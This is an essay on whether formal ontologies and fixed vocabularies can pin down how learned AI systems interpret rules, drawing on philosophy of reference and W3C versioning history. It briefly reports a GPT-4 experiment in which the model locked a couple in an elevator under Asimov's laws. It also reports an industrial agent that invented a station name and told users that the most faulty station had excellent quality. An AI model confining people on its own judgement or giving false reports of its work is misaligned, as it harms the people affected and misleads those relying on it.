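# Whether fixed ontologies can pin down the meaning of rules for learned AI systems

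## What would it mean to fix the meaning of a rule for a learned system?

In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable list of the categories and relations in some domain, with formal statements about how they are connected. Biomedical researchers and manufacturers use ontologies to combine data from sources that have different words for the same things. Some people hope that ontologies could also help to govern AI. They think that if the rules for AI systems used only terms from a fixed ontology, every system would interpret them the same way. This hope is hardest to assess for learned AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written instructions.

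Each term in an ontology has an identifier, a permanent name that usually has the form of a web address. The long form keeps different terms from having the same name. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes factory software in which "S1" is a milling machine in the aerospace configuration and a dispensing station in the pharmaceutical one. The shared name causes a problem only if the two configurations are merged. Each identifier also has axioms attached to it, which are formal statements that constrain the term, for example that every apartment building is a building and every building is an artefact.

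Some terms also get a full definition. *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing*, a section of an online AI textbook, defines an apartment building in OWL, the web ontology language, as a residential building with more than two units whose ownership is rental. This definition depends on other terms, which depend on others in turn, down to terms that nobody has defined. Ownership is one of these, as the textbook acknowledges: "The system has no idea what ownership actually means." People who adopt the ontology have to make sure for themselves that they use the word in the same way.

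OWL gives a category one extension, the set of all real or potential things that belong in it. In use, each agent, meaning any person or AI system that applies a rule to cases, has its own extension of a term, which is the set of cases to which that agent applies it. Nothing in the OWL file makes the agents' extensions match.

This matters less for a conventional program. Two copies given the same facts (eight units, rental) will always class the building as an apartment building, because a clerk has already made the difficult judgement that an unusual arrangement of leases counts as "rental". A language model receives the definition as text, along with a description of the building, and has to both interpret the leases and apply the definition. What it learned in training about leases and buildings also affects its decision.

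### How rules reach learned systems

One way to try to fix a rule's meaning is through training, where developers write principles in ordinary language and use them to produce or grade training data. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A model answers a harmful request, a copy of the model criticises the answer against one randomly drawn principle, and the original model revises it. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revisions. In a second phase, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and reinforcement learning trains the new model to produce the preferred kind. A model must interpret the principle both when it criticises and when it judges. As He and colleagues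 point out, it could read "minimize harm" as physical harm only, or as harm to feelings and reputations too, and could switch unpredictably between the readings. The new model would then learn a mixture of the two.

Neither of the best-known documents of this type resembles an ontology. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that it has replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long text that gives reasons, and that Claude uses this text to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. In the text itself, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that an ethical term they don't specify further should generally "signify whatever it normally does when used in that context". Even the hard constraints, which are absolute bans on things like helping with a bioweapons attack, are meant to be the deciding consideration only in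 flagrant cases, and Claude is meant to use judgement in unclear ones.

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document that ranks whose instructions prevail and gives short examples of compliant and non-compliant answers, often close to the boundary between them. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Two leading developers have been moving away from rules in fixed terms.

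An operator can also supply a rule when the system is used, by pasting a policy into the instructions of a general-purpose language model and asking whether a given item breaks it. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named this practice in *Policy-as-Prompt*. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), the method is attractive because an operator can change the system by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model, but it is too unstable to use on its own.

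Palla and colleagues at Spotify observed some of that instability. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, a list that paired each category label ("Hate", "Self Harm" and so on) with a description of the policy, and had it sort users' playlist requests using only those labels. A version of the policy with altered punctuation and a version with tighter phrasing had nearly the same average accuracy, 0.7890 and 0.7897, but the model sorted some requests differently under the two. Newer models may well be steadier, but *Case as Judge* (2026) lists small changes in policy wording among the things that can alter a moderation decision when the content hasn't changed.

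The interface of a software tool comes closest to an ontology. When a language model queries a database, the developers can give each field of the query a type and a closed list of allowed values. Chethan, of Siemens, shows what can go wrong without such a list. An AI agent, asked about faults at a factory's bonding station, looked up "BOND-1". No station had that name (the right one was "S4"), so the database returned nothing, and the agent reported excellent quality at the station with the most faults on the line that week. In an experiment with 72 tool calls across six industry configurations, the model invented 43% of the identifiers when it could type anything, and none when the tool accepted only names from the ontology. This gain is unsurprising, because a model that has to pick from a list can't make up a name, though it can still pick the wrong station.

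### Identifier, definition, decision

People who call a term "stable" could mean any of three things. The identifier is fixed if everyone keeps using the same name, such as ex:Vehicle (ex: abbreviates an invented web address), and nobody reuses it for something else. The definition is fixed if the axioms and explanatory text under that name don't change. The decisions are fixed if agents keep sorting the same cases the same way, whether they are two systems at the same time or one system before and after an update.

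Lawyers have a standard example of the gap between defining a rule's terms and deciding a case. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park, which he thought plainly covered an automobile. As *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999), a law review article, recounts, Lon Fuller replied by asking about a Second World War military truck on a pedestal as a memorial, and others have since asked about ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs.

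A park ordinance in Cabarrus County defines a vehicle as any means of conveyance except baby carriages and non-motorized bicycles or tricycles, and it explicitly includes sleds and pushcarts. This settles whether a pram or a bicycle counts. Read literally, the definition also seems to include wheelchairs, which is probably not what anyone wanted. It doesn't settle whether the truck on its pedestal counts, because the truck once carried soldiers but now carries nobody. Legal theorists call the ever-present possibility of such cases "open texture."

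The question is whether fixing the identifier, or both the identifier and the definition, also fixes the decisions that people in the park have to live with. He and colleagues give an example of a fixed text that left a lot to interpretation. They put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. After a passenger told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. Told later that some time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, on the ground that holding them longer risked more harm than good.

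### Ten objects and two agents

Suppose two agents, A and B, enforce the rule "no ex:Vehicle in the park". Both read the same entry for ex:Vehicle, which has an axiom that every vehicle is an artefact and a note that a vehicle is a means of transport. Each agent must then decide which of ten objects the rule bans.

| Object | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Car | vehicle | vehicle |
| Bus | vehicle | vehicle |
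| Ambulance | vehicle | vehicle |
| Bicycle | vehicle | vehicle |
| E-scooter | vehicle | not a vehicle |
| Delivery robot | vehicle | not a vehicle |
| Tank on a plinth | not a vehicle | vehicle |
| Wheelchair | not a vehicle | not a vehicle |
| Pram | not a vehicle | not a vehicle |
| Toy car | not a vehicle | not a vehicle |

Either list is defensible. A can argue that the tank doesn't move, and B can argue that an e-scooter is more like roller skates than like a car. Both agents use the same identifier and definition, but the extensions they assign differ on three objects.

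The disagreement rate puts a number on this. It is the probability that a case, drawn from a stated set, falls in one agent's extension and not in the other's. If p(x) is the share of cases that are of type x, then

D = the sum of p(x) over every x that exactly one of the two agents counts as a vehicle.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure for AI agents. That measure also allows a neutral verdict and counts contradictions only among the cases that both agents decide. There is no neutral verdict at a park gate, so the simpler measure is enough here.

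With the ten objects weighted equally, each has p(x) = 0.1 and D is 30%. But objects don't arrive at a park in equal numbers. Suppose that out of every 1,000 arrivals, six are e-scooters, three are delivery robots and one is a tank on a plinth. Now D = 0.006 + 0.003 + 0.001, or 1%, although neither agent has changed. An inspector who compared their decisions on 100 random arrivals would have a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no disagreement, and might then reasonably conclude that A and B mean the same thing by "vehicle".

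Then a rental company sets up next to the gate, and e-scooters become a fifth of all arrivals. The disagreement rate rises to just over 20%, although the ontology is the same and neither agent has changed its behaviour on any object. The agents had seemed to share the term because the objects they disagree about were rare.

A disagreement rate means little unless we know which cases were tested, and cases chosen to be difficult can overstate disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs of AI models agreed only about 70% of the time on whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. But the answers came from scenarios that the researchers had built to force a choice between two values, and agreement could be much higher on everyday requests.

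### Common ground, or cover for differences

One argument for a fixed vocabulary is that it would help agents recognise when different names refer to the same thing. Chethan describes a temperature sensor on a soldering line that process engineers call TT-4201, the control program calls %IW64 and the production software calls ReflowZone4. An AI agent that doesn't know these names refer to one device will treat it as three. *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing* argues that companies gain from being able to exchange data, so they should tend to converge on standard ontologies or at least build mappings between their own. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that ontologies could give AI agents common definitions, but cautions that consistent terms don't guarantee correct facts. A shared vocabulary would also make disagreements easier to see. If A filed its decisions under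 "vehicle" and B under "conveyance", nobody could easily tell that they disagreed about scooters. OpenAI defends its Model Spec on similar grounds, arguing that published rules help people to coordinate even when they disagree.

Sceptics worry about what people will infer from the shared label. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 protocols through which AI agents exchange messages and call tools. Most deliver messages and define their format well, but offer little for checking that the receiver understood a message as the sender meant it. An instruction to book a flight to Springfield can pass every format check without specifying which Springfield. They write that "standardizing communication is not the same as standardizing understanding". They also recall that the agent languages of the 1990s and early 2000s had formal ontologies, which often proved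 too rigid for open-ended settings.

Schoenegger and colleagues describe how the failure might look in practice. One agent sets policy and tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The first agent means cases that raise any concern, but the second takes "high-risk" to mean only severe cases. Genuine threats get through, and both agents proceed as if they were enforcing the same policy. OpenAI seems aware of this danger in its own drafting, since it wants the Model Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

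These views conflict less than they seem to. With ex:Vehicle in place, a park manager can compare A's and B's decisions and find the three objects on which they disagree. But a manager who never makes the comparison sees the same identifier and definition, and has good reason to assume that A and B agree on everything.

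## How much of a term's meaning do formal axioms settle?

Before anyone writes an axiom, ex:Vehicle could stand for any collection of things, and each axiom rules out some of the possibilities. Logicians make this exact using interpretations. An interpretation consists of a set of objects, a subset of those objects for each class name, and a set of pairs for each relation name. For "can carry", each pair has a carrier and its load. An interpretation satisfies a list of axioms if every axiom is true under it, and a statement follows from the axioms if it is true under every interpretation that satisfies them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standards for both RDF and OWL, and its *RDF 1.1 Semantics* sets out this approach for RDF, the simpler language that OWL extends.

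### From 64 interpretations to four

A small example world contains only six objects: a car, an e-scooter, a toy car, a doll, a horse and a rider. The horse and the rider are animals, and the other four are artefacts. The car, the e-scooter and the horse can each carry the rider, and the toy car can carry the doll. The term ex:Car applies only to the full-size car. Everyone agrees on these facts, and the only open question is which objects are vehicles. Each object either is or isn't a vehicle, so ex:Vehicle has 2^6 = 64 possible extensions before four axioms reduce the number.

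| Axiom | What it removes | Interpretations left |
|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle is an artefact | Any that include the horse or the rider | 16 |
| No vehicle is an animal | Nothing more, since no artefact here is an animal | 16 |
| Every vehicle can carry something | Any that include the doll | 8 |
| Every car is a vehicle | Any that leave out the car | 4 |

The vehicles are the car and the e-scooter under one of the remaining four interpretations, and the car and the toy car under another. The second looks silly, but it breaks none of the axioms, because a toy car is an artefact, isn't an animal and can carry a doll.

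The axioms imply that the car is a vehicle and the horse isn't. They don't settle whether the e-scooter is a vehicle, since it is one under two of the four interpretations and not under the other two. A reasoner, a program that draws inferences from an ontology, would leave the question open. Some older AI systems would have answered "no", because they treated anything they couldn't prove as false. Legg's *Ontologies on the Semantic Web* gives the example of a personnel system that has no record of someone's job at the company and infers that the person doesn't work there. Treating unproven statements as false isn't safe on the Web, where the missing fact may be on another site, and OWL doesn't do it.

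A fifth axiom, that every vehicle can carry a person, would exclude the toy car but leave open whether the e-scooter is a vehicle. Defining a vehicle as any artefact that can carry a person would leave only one interpretation, in which the vehicles are the car and the e-scooter. This works only because everyone has already agreed about what can carry what. In a real park, the definition also covers the benches. And agents A and B, who disagreed about whether the tank on its plinth was a vehicle, can now disagree about whether it "can carry" anyone.

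Hayes and Halpin (2008) argue in *In Defense of Ambiguity* that adding detail to an ontology can make its terms more ambiguous. For example, if an ontology specifies only that people have mailboxes and friends, nobody needs to ask what a person is. Some more ambitious ontologies distinguish things that persist through time from things that are stretched out in time, like a history, while others reject the distinction. Software that confuses the two notions may infer that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, is both 52 and 7 years old. This is consistent with the fact that adding an axiom can't bring back an interpretation that earlier axioms excluded, because the ambiguity comes from new vocabulary, which introduces a distinction that earlier users of "person" never had to take a side on.

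Ontology researchers don't generally expect axioms to settle a term's meaning completely. In an influential account by Nicola Guarino and colleagues, ontology designers have certain interpretations in mind and choose axioms so that the permitted interpretations match these as closely as possible. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) stresses that the result is an approximation. According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), ontologies that also permit unintended interpretations are "more the rule than the exception".

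### Swapping the car and the horse

The count of 64 applies when the interpretation of every term except ex:Vehicle is held fixed. A reasoner can't hold the others fixed, because ex:Artefact and ex:Animal are also just names with axioms attached. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the fact that all the terms can be reinterpreted to argue that no theory can by itself single out what its words refer to.

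His argument starts from any interpretation that satisfies the axioms and shuffles its objects, so that π(x) takes the place of x. Replacing each x with π(x) in the extension of every class and in every pair of every relation gives a second interpretation. An object x was in the old extension of ex:Vehicle exactly when π(x) is in the new one, and the same goes for every other term. Whether an axiom is true depends only on how the extensions overlap and how the relations connect objects. The shuffle preserves both, so the second interpretation also satisfies every axiom.

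In the six-object world, suppose the shuffle swaps the car with the horse and leaves everything else in place. If the vehicles were the car and the e-scooter, they are now the horse and the e-scooter. The axiom that no vehicle is an animal still holds, because ex:Animal now covers the car and the rider. The axiom that every vehicle is an artefact also holds, because ex:Artefact now covers the horse. Halpin (2009) makes the same point in *Sense and Reference on the Web* with a single statement, that Gustave Eiffel was the architect of the Eiffel Tower. Formally, the two names could just as well swap referents, or denote the numbers 1 and 2.

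More axioms don't help, since the shuffle works however many there are. Putnam argues that it doesn't help either to add a statement that "vehicle" refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to people's use of the word. *Einleitung* (2025), an introduction to a German collection of his essays, explains that the added theory has several interpretations too, and so does anything one adds to explain it. It also notes that philosophers dispute whether he needed the mathematics to make the point. His answer seems to me too strong for human speakers, who can stand in a causal relation to cars without anyone writing it down.

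His answer is harder to avoid when applied to an ontology, because anything its developers add to the file is another axiom or more text.

A reader at a park gate can tell that ex:Vehicle doesn't mean horses because the identifier contains an English word. Many biomedical ontologies use codes instead (IAO_0000115 is the identifier for "definition"), and a reader who had only the codes and the axioms would struggle to work out what the terms mean. *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies* (Barton, Fabry and Ethier, 2024) gives an example in which F_002 is something that has an F_003, and F_003 is a function that belongs to an F_002. The intended meanings are "chair" and "chair function", but tables and doors fit equally well. Labels and definitions in ordinary language reduce the problem, so *What is an Ontology?* (2018) treats annotations as part of the ontology, alongside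 the logical theory, and gives them a role in conveying the intended interpretation. They don't remove the problem, because ordinary words can also be interpreted in more than one way.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty that he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines words only in Chinese could look things up forever without finding out what any of the words were about. Wilks (2008), in *The Semantic Web*, recalls a similar complaint by the philosopher David Lewis, who used the name "markerese" for codings that translate words into further symbols without connecting them to anything outside language.

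Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses, and building the others from these. A camera at the park gate, trained on labelled photographs, would have such a connection, which would rule out the swap of car and horse but wouldn't settle how to classify the e-scooter. Two cameras trained on different photographs could both be well connected to the world and still classify the e-scooter differently, as A and B do.

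### Water, vehicles and harm

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name doesn't get its reference from a description. Someone names a thing in a "baptism", and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. The name "Gustave Eiffel" would still refer to the same man if he had never built a tower. Putnam extended the idea to substances. He imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. A visitor from Earth who called it water would be wrong, even if it fitted every description of water the visitor knew. Most people can't test a liquid's chemical composition or tell an elm from a beech, and Putnam thought they rely on experts who can.

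Lewis replied to the shuffling argument by saying that the world has natural divisions. Samples of water resemble one another in a way that a horse and an e-scooter don't. He argued that when several interpretations fit everything people say, the correct one assigns the most natural groupings to the words.

This works well for "water" because two agents who disagree about whether a clear liquid is water can send a sample to a laboratory, and the result doesn't depend on what either believed.

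For "vehicle", Lewis's reply settles the case of the horse but offers little help with the e-scooter, because A's and B's extensions follow divisions in nature equally closely. Vehicles have no hidden composition for a laboratory to find. An expert in traffic law could only report what some authority had decided, or make the decision themselves.

"Harm" is a mixed case. A doctor can test whether a drug damages the liver, but no clinical test can settle whether "minimize harm" covers hurt feelings and lost reputations, an ambiguity that He and colleagues pointed out. Rules for AI systems contain many more words like "harm" and "vehicle" than words like "water".

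Even in science, experts don't always keep a term's meaning fixed. Wilks gives the example of fruit-fly gene names. Biologists tie each name to a stretch of DNA, and they revise which stretch it refers to as they learn more about how the gene works. The referent of "rutabaga" had changed significantly several times in a decade, and most biologists were content to keep using the name. Wilks thinks this directly refutes Putnam's view that science can ultimately anchor meaning. That goes too far, since the example doesn't affect the chemistry of water, but it does show that having experts isn't enough to fix a term's meaning.

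Barton and colleagues use one of Putnam's examples to show that ontology authors may have to choose between keeping a term's definition and keeping the things it was applied to. If we discovered that cats were robots sent by Martians, English speakers would probably go on calling them cats. But an ontology term C_001, defined as an animal that meows, would turn out to have no members on Earth. If the ontology's authors kept that definition, they would have to create a new term, C_002, for robots that meow and move the label "cat" to it.

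### Who decides what a URI means?

The people who built the Semantic Web argued about this in 2003. Their project was to publish data on the Web in a form that programs can interpret. Ontology identifiers are usually URIs, a class of names that includes web addresses. Berners-Lee held that each URI identifies one thing, and that its owner decides which. In a message that Booth (2003) quotes, he pointed out that the Web depends on this, because whoever makes a link assumes that the address will stand for the same page anywhere in the world.

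Pat Hayes, main author of RDF's formal semantics, thought it made no sense to expect names in general to identify things uniquely. Hayes (2003) wrote on a W3C mailing list that what a name denotes is always relative to an interpretation. Axioms usually allow many interpretations. According to Halpin's history of the dispute, Hayes ended up calling the idea of unique identification "crazy".

They were partly talking about different things. Hayes and Halpin later distinguished access from reference. A web page's address gives access to the page, so anyone can type it in and see what comes back. A URI for the Eiffel Tower can only return a description of the tower, and the same is true of ex:Vehicle. Berners-Lee's link example is convincing because it is about access.

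Halpin compares Berners-Lee's position to Kripke's, with the registration of a domain name as the baptism. Someone who wanted to know what a URI meant could look up the owner and call them. But the owner would have to answer in words, and Hayes and Halpin argue that this brings the ambiguity back. They add that what a name refers to can change as people pass it on. In a well-known example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" may once have named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo took it to name an island.

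The owner's position is stronger for rules than for towers, because the owner of a rule may have the authority to decide hard cases. If the parks department owns ex:Vehicle and announces that e-scooters count as vehicles, then they do. But the announcement is a new decision that wasn't in the axioms A and B had already read.

Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Halpin proposed that the meaning of a URI is its use by a community. He also built a search system on this idea. It used people's judgements about ordinary web pages to find relevant URIs, and did considerably better than the baseline. But finding a relevant URI for a query is easier than deciding whether the URI applies to an e-scooter.

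Wilks argues that formal notations depend on natural language and can't avoid its shifts in meaning. For example, we still "dial" numbers on phones without dials. He reports that Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge in logic, suffered from "predicate drift": its terms no longer meant what the programmers had meant by them 20 years earlier. Carroll (2009), an engineer, thought some looseness was healthy, because a term tied too tightly to other terms becomes useless as the world changes.

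If use fixes meaning, a shared identifier doesn't guarantee shared meaning, since two groups can use it differently without noticing. Hayes and Halpin describe two people who were amazed to find that they disagreed about whether a fitted carpet was "in" an office or "part of" it. It took more than an hour to find out why. One thought of an office as a place that people can occupy, and the other as a volume of space bounded by walls. The difference had never mattered in any conversation they'd had before.

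W3C has not taken a side on what fixes the meaning of a URI. An early draft of one RDF document said that the meaning of RDF data included a "social meaning", but the working group couldn't agree on this and took it out. A 2002 draft of W3C's *RDF Semantics* took no position on whether a URI owner's statements should be definitive. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) still states that, apart from a few special terms, what a URI denotes is "not defined by this specification". A companion draft, W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2025), allows that constraints from outside the formal semantics may also determine what a URI denotes. W3C therefore doesn't claim that OWL or RDF will fix the meaning of "vehicle". Legg notes that the Semantic Web lets anybody create names but needs the producers and consumers of data to agree on what each name refers to.

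### Does a new term change the old ones?

Some philosophers hold that the meanings of all words depend on one another, so that changing one changes the rest. This view, called meaning holism, would be a problem for anyone who wants to add terms to an ontology while keeping the existing meanings fixed. Adding a new heart disease to a medical ontology, for example, would change the meaning of "disease" and of every other term in the connected ontologies.

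Barton and colleagues show that how much a new axiom changes the meanings of existing terms depends on what one counts as a term's meaning. They first define it broadly, as all the necessary and sufficient conditions for the term that follow from the ontology's defining statements. If an ontology has the axiom that every squirrel is an animal, adding that every koala is an animal doesn't change the meaning of "squirrel", because nothing new follows about what it takes to be a squirrel. Extreme holism is therefore false under this definition. But adding that every black squirrel is a squirrel does change the meaning of "squirrel", because it supplies a new sufficient condition. It would therefore still be nearly impossible to extend a large ontology without changing the meanings of its general terms.

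They therefore prefer a narrower definition that counts only non-trivial necessary conditions. On this definition, adding "every tram is a vehicle" does not change the meaning of "vehicle", but adding "every artefact has a maker" does, since it now follows that every vehicle has a maker. Changes mostly pass from general terms to specific ones. One exception is "no vehicle is a building", which adds a condition to both terms.

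The result helps people who maintain ontologies see which additions to worry about. It has two weaknesses as an answer to holism. First, it requires ontology authors to mark which statements define a term and which only report facts about it. W. V. Quine denied that anyone can draw this line, and Barton and colleagues know of hardly any ontology where it is even attempted. Second, the choice of the narrower definition rests partly on convenience, since the broad one would make common practice unworkable.

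Their "meaning" is also a collection of axioms rather than an extension. If the parks department adds a separate term, ex:MobilityDevice, and no axiom connects it to ex:Vehicle, the meaning of ex:Vehicle stays the same under either definition. But an agent that reads the list might conclude that e-scooters now belong under the new term and stop counting them as vehicles.

### What axioms are good for

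A reasoner can find contradictions, which is very useful for catching mistakes. Hayes and Halpin describe an ontology in which nothing is both a person and a web page. Dan Connolly, who worked at W3C, has a home page, and somebody uses its address as a name for him and records that it lives in Kansas. Since only people live in places, the reasoner infers that the web page is also a person and reports a contradiction. It can't determine whether the record or the axiom is wrong, but the report alerts people to the problem.

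A reasoner could also compare A's and B's decisions in place of the park manager, provided that their logs use the same identifiers for the objects and for ex:Vehicle. It would find a contradiction in the merged logs for each disputed object. This works only for objects that both agents have already judged, and only if somebody runs the check, since W3C does not require software to look for inconsistencies.

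Axioms also make inferences safe to share. In an exchange with Graham Klyne, Booth (2011) agreed that the goal was less to make reference unambiguous than to make inference reliable. If a conclusion holds under every interpretation that satisfies the axioms, it holds under whichever one a user has in mind. A and B interpret ex:Vehicle differently, but if either classes something as a vehicle, both can infer from that record that it is an artefact. The inference still depends on the record being correct, and B would reject A's record about the e-scooter.

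For a few terms, a definition settles nearly everything. Barton and colleagues mention "fortnight", a period of fourteen days. The meaning of numbers is settled even more firmly, because W3C fixes what the standard names for data types, such as decimal numbers, refer to. An interpretation that shuffled these would violate the standard. People writing rules can use such terms with confidence. If the park bans vehicles over three tonnes, A and B can weigh the tank and agree that it is too heavy, even if they still disagree about whether it is a vehicle.

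## What happened when ontologies changed while their identifiers stayed the same?

Few ontologies keep the same axioms for long. Maintainers correct, extend and adapt them to new purposes, and each time they have to decide whether a changed term keeps its identifier. If it does, old data and programs that use the term acquire a definition their creators never chose. If it gets a new identifier, links between data sets break and many people keep using the old one.

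### Bridges and universities

Klein and Fensel, in *Ontology versioning on the Semantic Web* (2001), traced changes in ontologies to three sources. The domain itself can change, as when two university departments merge. The shared conception of the domain can also change while the domain stays the same. Their example is an ontology of Amsterdam's roads, cycle tracks, canals and bridges. When someone adapts it from cycling to boating, a bridge changes from a way across a canal to a time-consuming obstacle. Finally, someone may change only the formal specification, for example by translating the ontology into another logical language. Translators aim to preserve the meaning, but Klein and Fensel note that in practice it often changes.

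Their main example comes from Dutch higher education. The first version of a small ontology defined a university as an institute of higher education that provides academic education. The second version added a separate class for institutes that provide professional education. This did no harm to existing data because the definition of "University" had not changed. In 2000 the Dutch government let both types of institute call themselves universities, so a third version defined a university as an institute that provides academic or professional education.

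A program that applies the new definition to old web pages makes no false inferences, but it can no longer infer that a "University" on an old page offers academic education, although all of them did. The reverse case is worse, because a program that still uses the old definition will wrongly infer from a new page about a professional institute that the institute offers academic education. The word "University" on a page doesn't show which definition the page's author had in mind.

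Klein and Fensel call a revision backward compatible if the new version interprets old data correctly. Nobody can promise that today's version will interpret all future data correctly, because nobody knows what later versions will contain.

### When does a change deserve a new identifier?

An early W3C specification recommended giving a vocabulary a new address whenever it changed. Klein and Fensel thought this too strict, and cited the experience of Dublin Core, a set of standard terms for describing documents. Its maintainers published more precise definitions under a new address, so librarians had to work with several identifiers for equivalent concepts. This caused a lot of annoyance, and the maintainers went back to one address for all versions.

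Klein and Fensel proposed that every edited file should get a new file address, but that the ontology should get a new identifier only when the conception behind it had changed. If the logical definitions stayed the same, whoever revised the ontology would decide whether the conception had changed. A year later, *Ontology versioning and change detection on the Web*, by Klein, Fensel and colleagues, called for a new identifier after any change to the logical definitions, even one meant only to describe the same concept more fully, such as adding a fuel type to the class "Car". To limit the disruption, it proposed a two-part version number, so that programs could treat concepts as equivalent if their identifiers differed only in the minor number.

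A person still has to judge whether a concept has changed. Klein and colleagues say that no program can determine this, although programs can suggest likely answers.

### Ways to record a version

OWL 2, the current version of the language, lets an ontology have a permanent address, where readers should find the latest version, and a separate address for each version. Authors can also mark a term as deprecated or declare a new version backward compatible with an earlier one. These labels are annotations, so they don't affect a reasoner's inferences. The identifiers of individual terms usually stay the same across versions, so a data set that contains only the statement "this tank is an ex:Vehicle" doesn't show which version its author had read.

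Jeff Heflin and Zhengxiang Pan proposed a stronger remedy in 2004. In their formal semantics, each web resource commits to a particular version of an ontology, and what follows from the data depends on which version is used to query it. A later version can use data committed to an earlier one if its authors have declared the two compatible. A program could then query the old Dutch pages under the old definition and the new pages under the new one. This works only if publishers record which version they used and ontology authors judge compatibility correctly.

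Klein and Fensel made the related suggestion that a data set should name the lowest version that contains every term it uses. If version 1.1 adds a concept D and version 1.2 adds E, data that use D but not E should cite 1.1. Programs with either version can then read the data.

An author who creates a new identifier can connect it to the old one with owl:sameAs, a statement that two identifiers name the same thing. A reasoner then applies everything stated under either name to both. Halpin, Hayes and colleagues examined a random sample of these links in 2010 and found that people often used them for things that were only similar or closely related. A wrong link can do a lot of damage because identity carries over from one link to the next. If someone equates a city with its metropolitan region, a reasoner will give the region's population as a second figure for the city and for every other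 identifier already linked to the city by owl:sameAs.

### The dispute over "broader"

W3C's records document one such decision almost week by week. SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System, is a W3C vocabulary for publishing thesauri, library subject headings and similar lists on the Web. Its term skos:broader links a concept to a more general one, for example "love" to "emotion". The *SKOS Core Vocabulary Specification*, a W3C draft from 2005, declared the term transitive, so if A had the broader concept B, and B had the broader concept C, a reasoner could infer that A had the broader concept C. The draft gave the term the status "testing", which meant that it might still change, though probably not radically.

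In January 2008, Schreiber (2008), a co-chair of the working group, proposed dropping transitivity. He argued that SKOS should follow thesaurus editors, who use "broader term" to link a concept to its direct parent. For people who wanted the whole chain, he proposed a second term, skos:broaderTransitive. Every "broader" link would also count as a "broaderTransitive" link, but only "broaderTransitive" links would chain.

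Users couldn't each choose whether "broader" was transitive. Isaac gave the example of John, whose thesaurus doesn't treat it as transitive, and Mary, whose thesaurus does. Mary adds a statement to her data that skos:broader is transitive. When a program loads both thesauri, it applies her statement to John's concepts too, because he uses the same identifier, and infers links he didn't intend.

The group also had to decide what to do about the identifier. All SKOS terms share a namespace, which is the common first part of their addresses, and this one contained the date 2004. Spero (2008) doubted that the group should keep it, since the new semantics weren't compatible with what he called "SKOS classic". At a meeting on 6 May, members considered three options:

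- keep the old namespace and leave out the discarded terms
- keep the old namespace and mark those terms as deprecated
- create a new namespace with only the new vocabulary

Sean Bechhofer, an editor of the specification, had suggested marking the terms as deprecated but preferred a new namespace. Schreiber thought keeping the old namespace would be confusing. Another member warned that some dependencies in a metadata registry would be difficult to track. According to the log published by W3C (2008), the group chose a new namespace with 2008 in its address.

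The new address appeared in a draft in June, and users soon complained. Vatant (2008) noted that many applications and published vocabularies used the old one, and asked whether there was "any solid reason" for the change. Laurent Le Meur of the news agency Agence France-Presse called the change a pain for implementers, who would have to modify their software and then argue endlessly about who had which SKOS. He agreed that an incompatible change to a finished standard should normally get a new namespace, but SKOS was still a draft, and he thought the changes affected side features.

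Miles (2008), the other editor, had supported the new namespace in May but wanted the old one back by July. He was hearing about new SKOS data every week and thought a move would probably take years, during which programs would have to handle both namespaces. He also asked for examples of published data that the new definition would make inconsistent. He knew of none, because everyone he knew of already used "broader" for direct links.

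Spero found an example in the Library of Congress Subject Headings, in a message that Houghton (2008) quotes. The headings link "Technological innovations" to the broader "Inventions", and "Inventions" to the still broader "Creative ability in technology". They also link the first heading directly to the last. The library's policy is to link each heading only to its immediate neighbours, so if the "broader" relation is transitive, an editor can delete the direct link because the other two imply it. If the relation isn't transitive, deleting the link loses information.

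Miles was right about consistency and Spero about inference. Removing an axiom only allows interpretations that the axiom had excluded. This can't make consistent data inconsistent, but a conclusion that used to follow may fail under one of these interpretations. The library's data would therefore pass any consistency check, but a search that relied on the inferred link would find fewer documents and report no error.

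Bechhofer (2008) feared this would happen to applications that relied on transitivity. Houghton, who published SKOS vocabularies at the library organisation OCLC, thought the group should have left "broader" unchanged and created skos:broaderNonTransitive for the new meaning.

Tim Berners-Lee suggested keeping the old namespace but giving the changed terms new names within it, according to W3C's *Last Call Comment* (2008). He sympathised with the people who wanted to keep the namespace, because the project needed critical mass and couldn't risk cutting off existing data. Bechhofer saw the group as caught between two bad options. He replied that renaming "broader" and "narrower" would remove much of the benefit of keeping the namespace.

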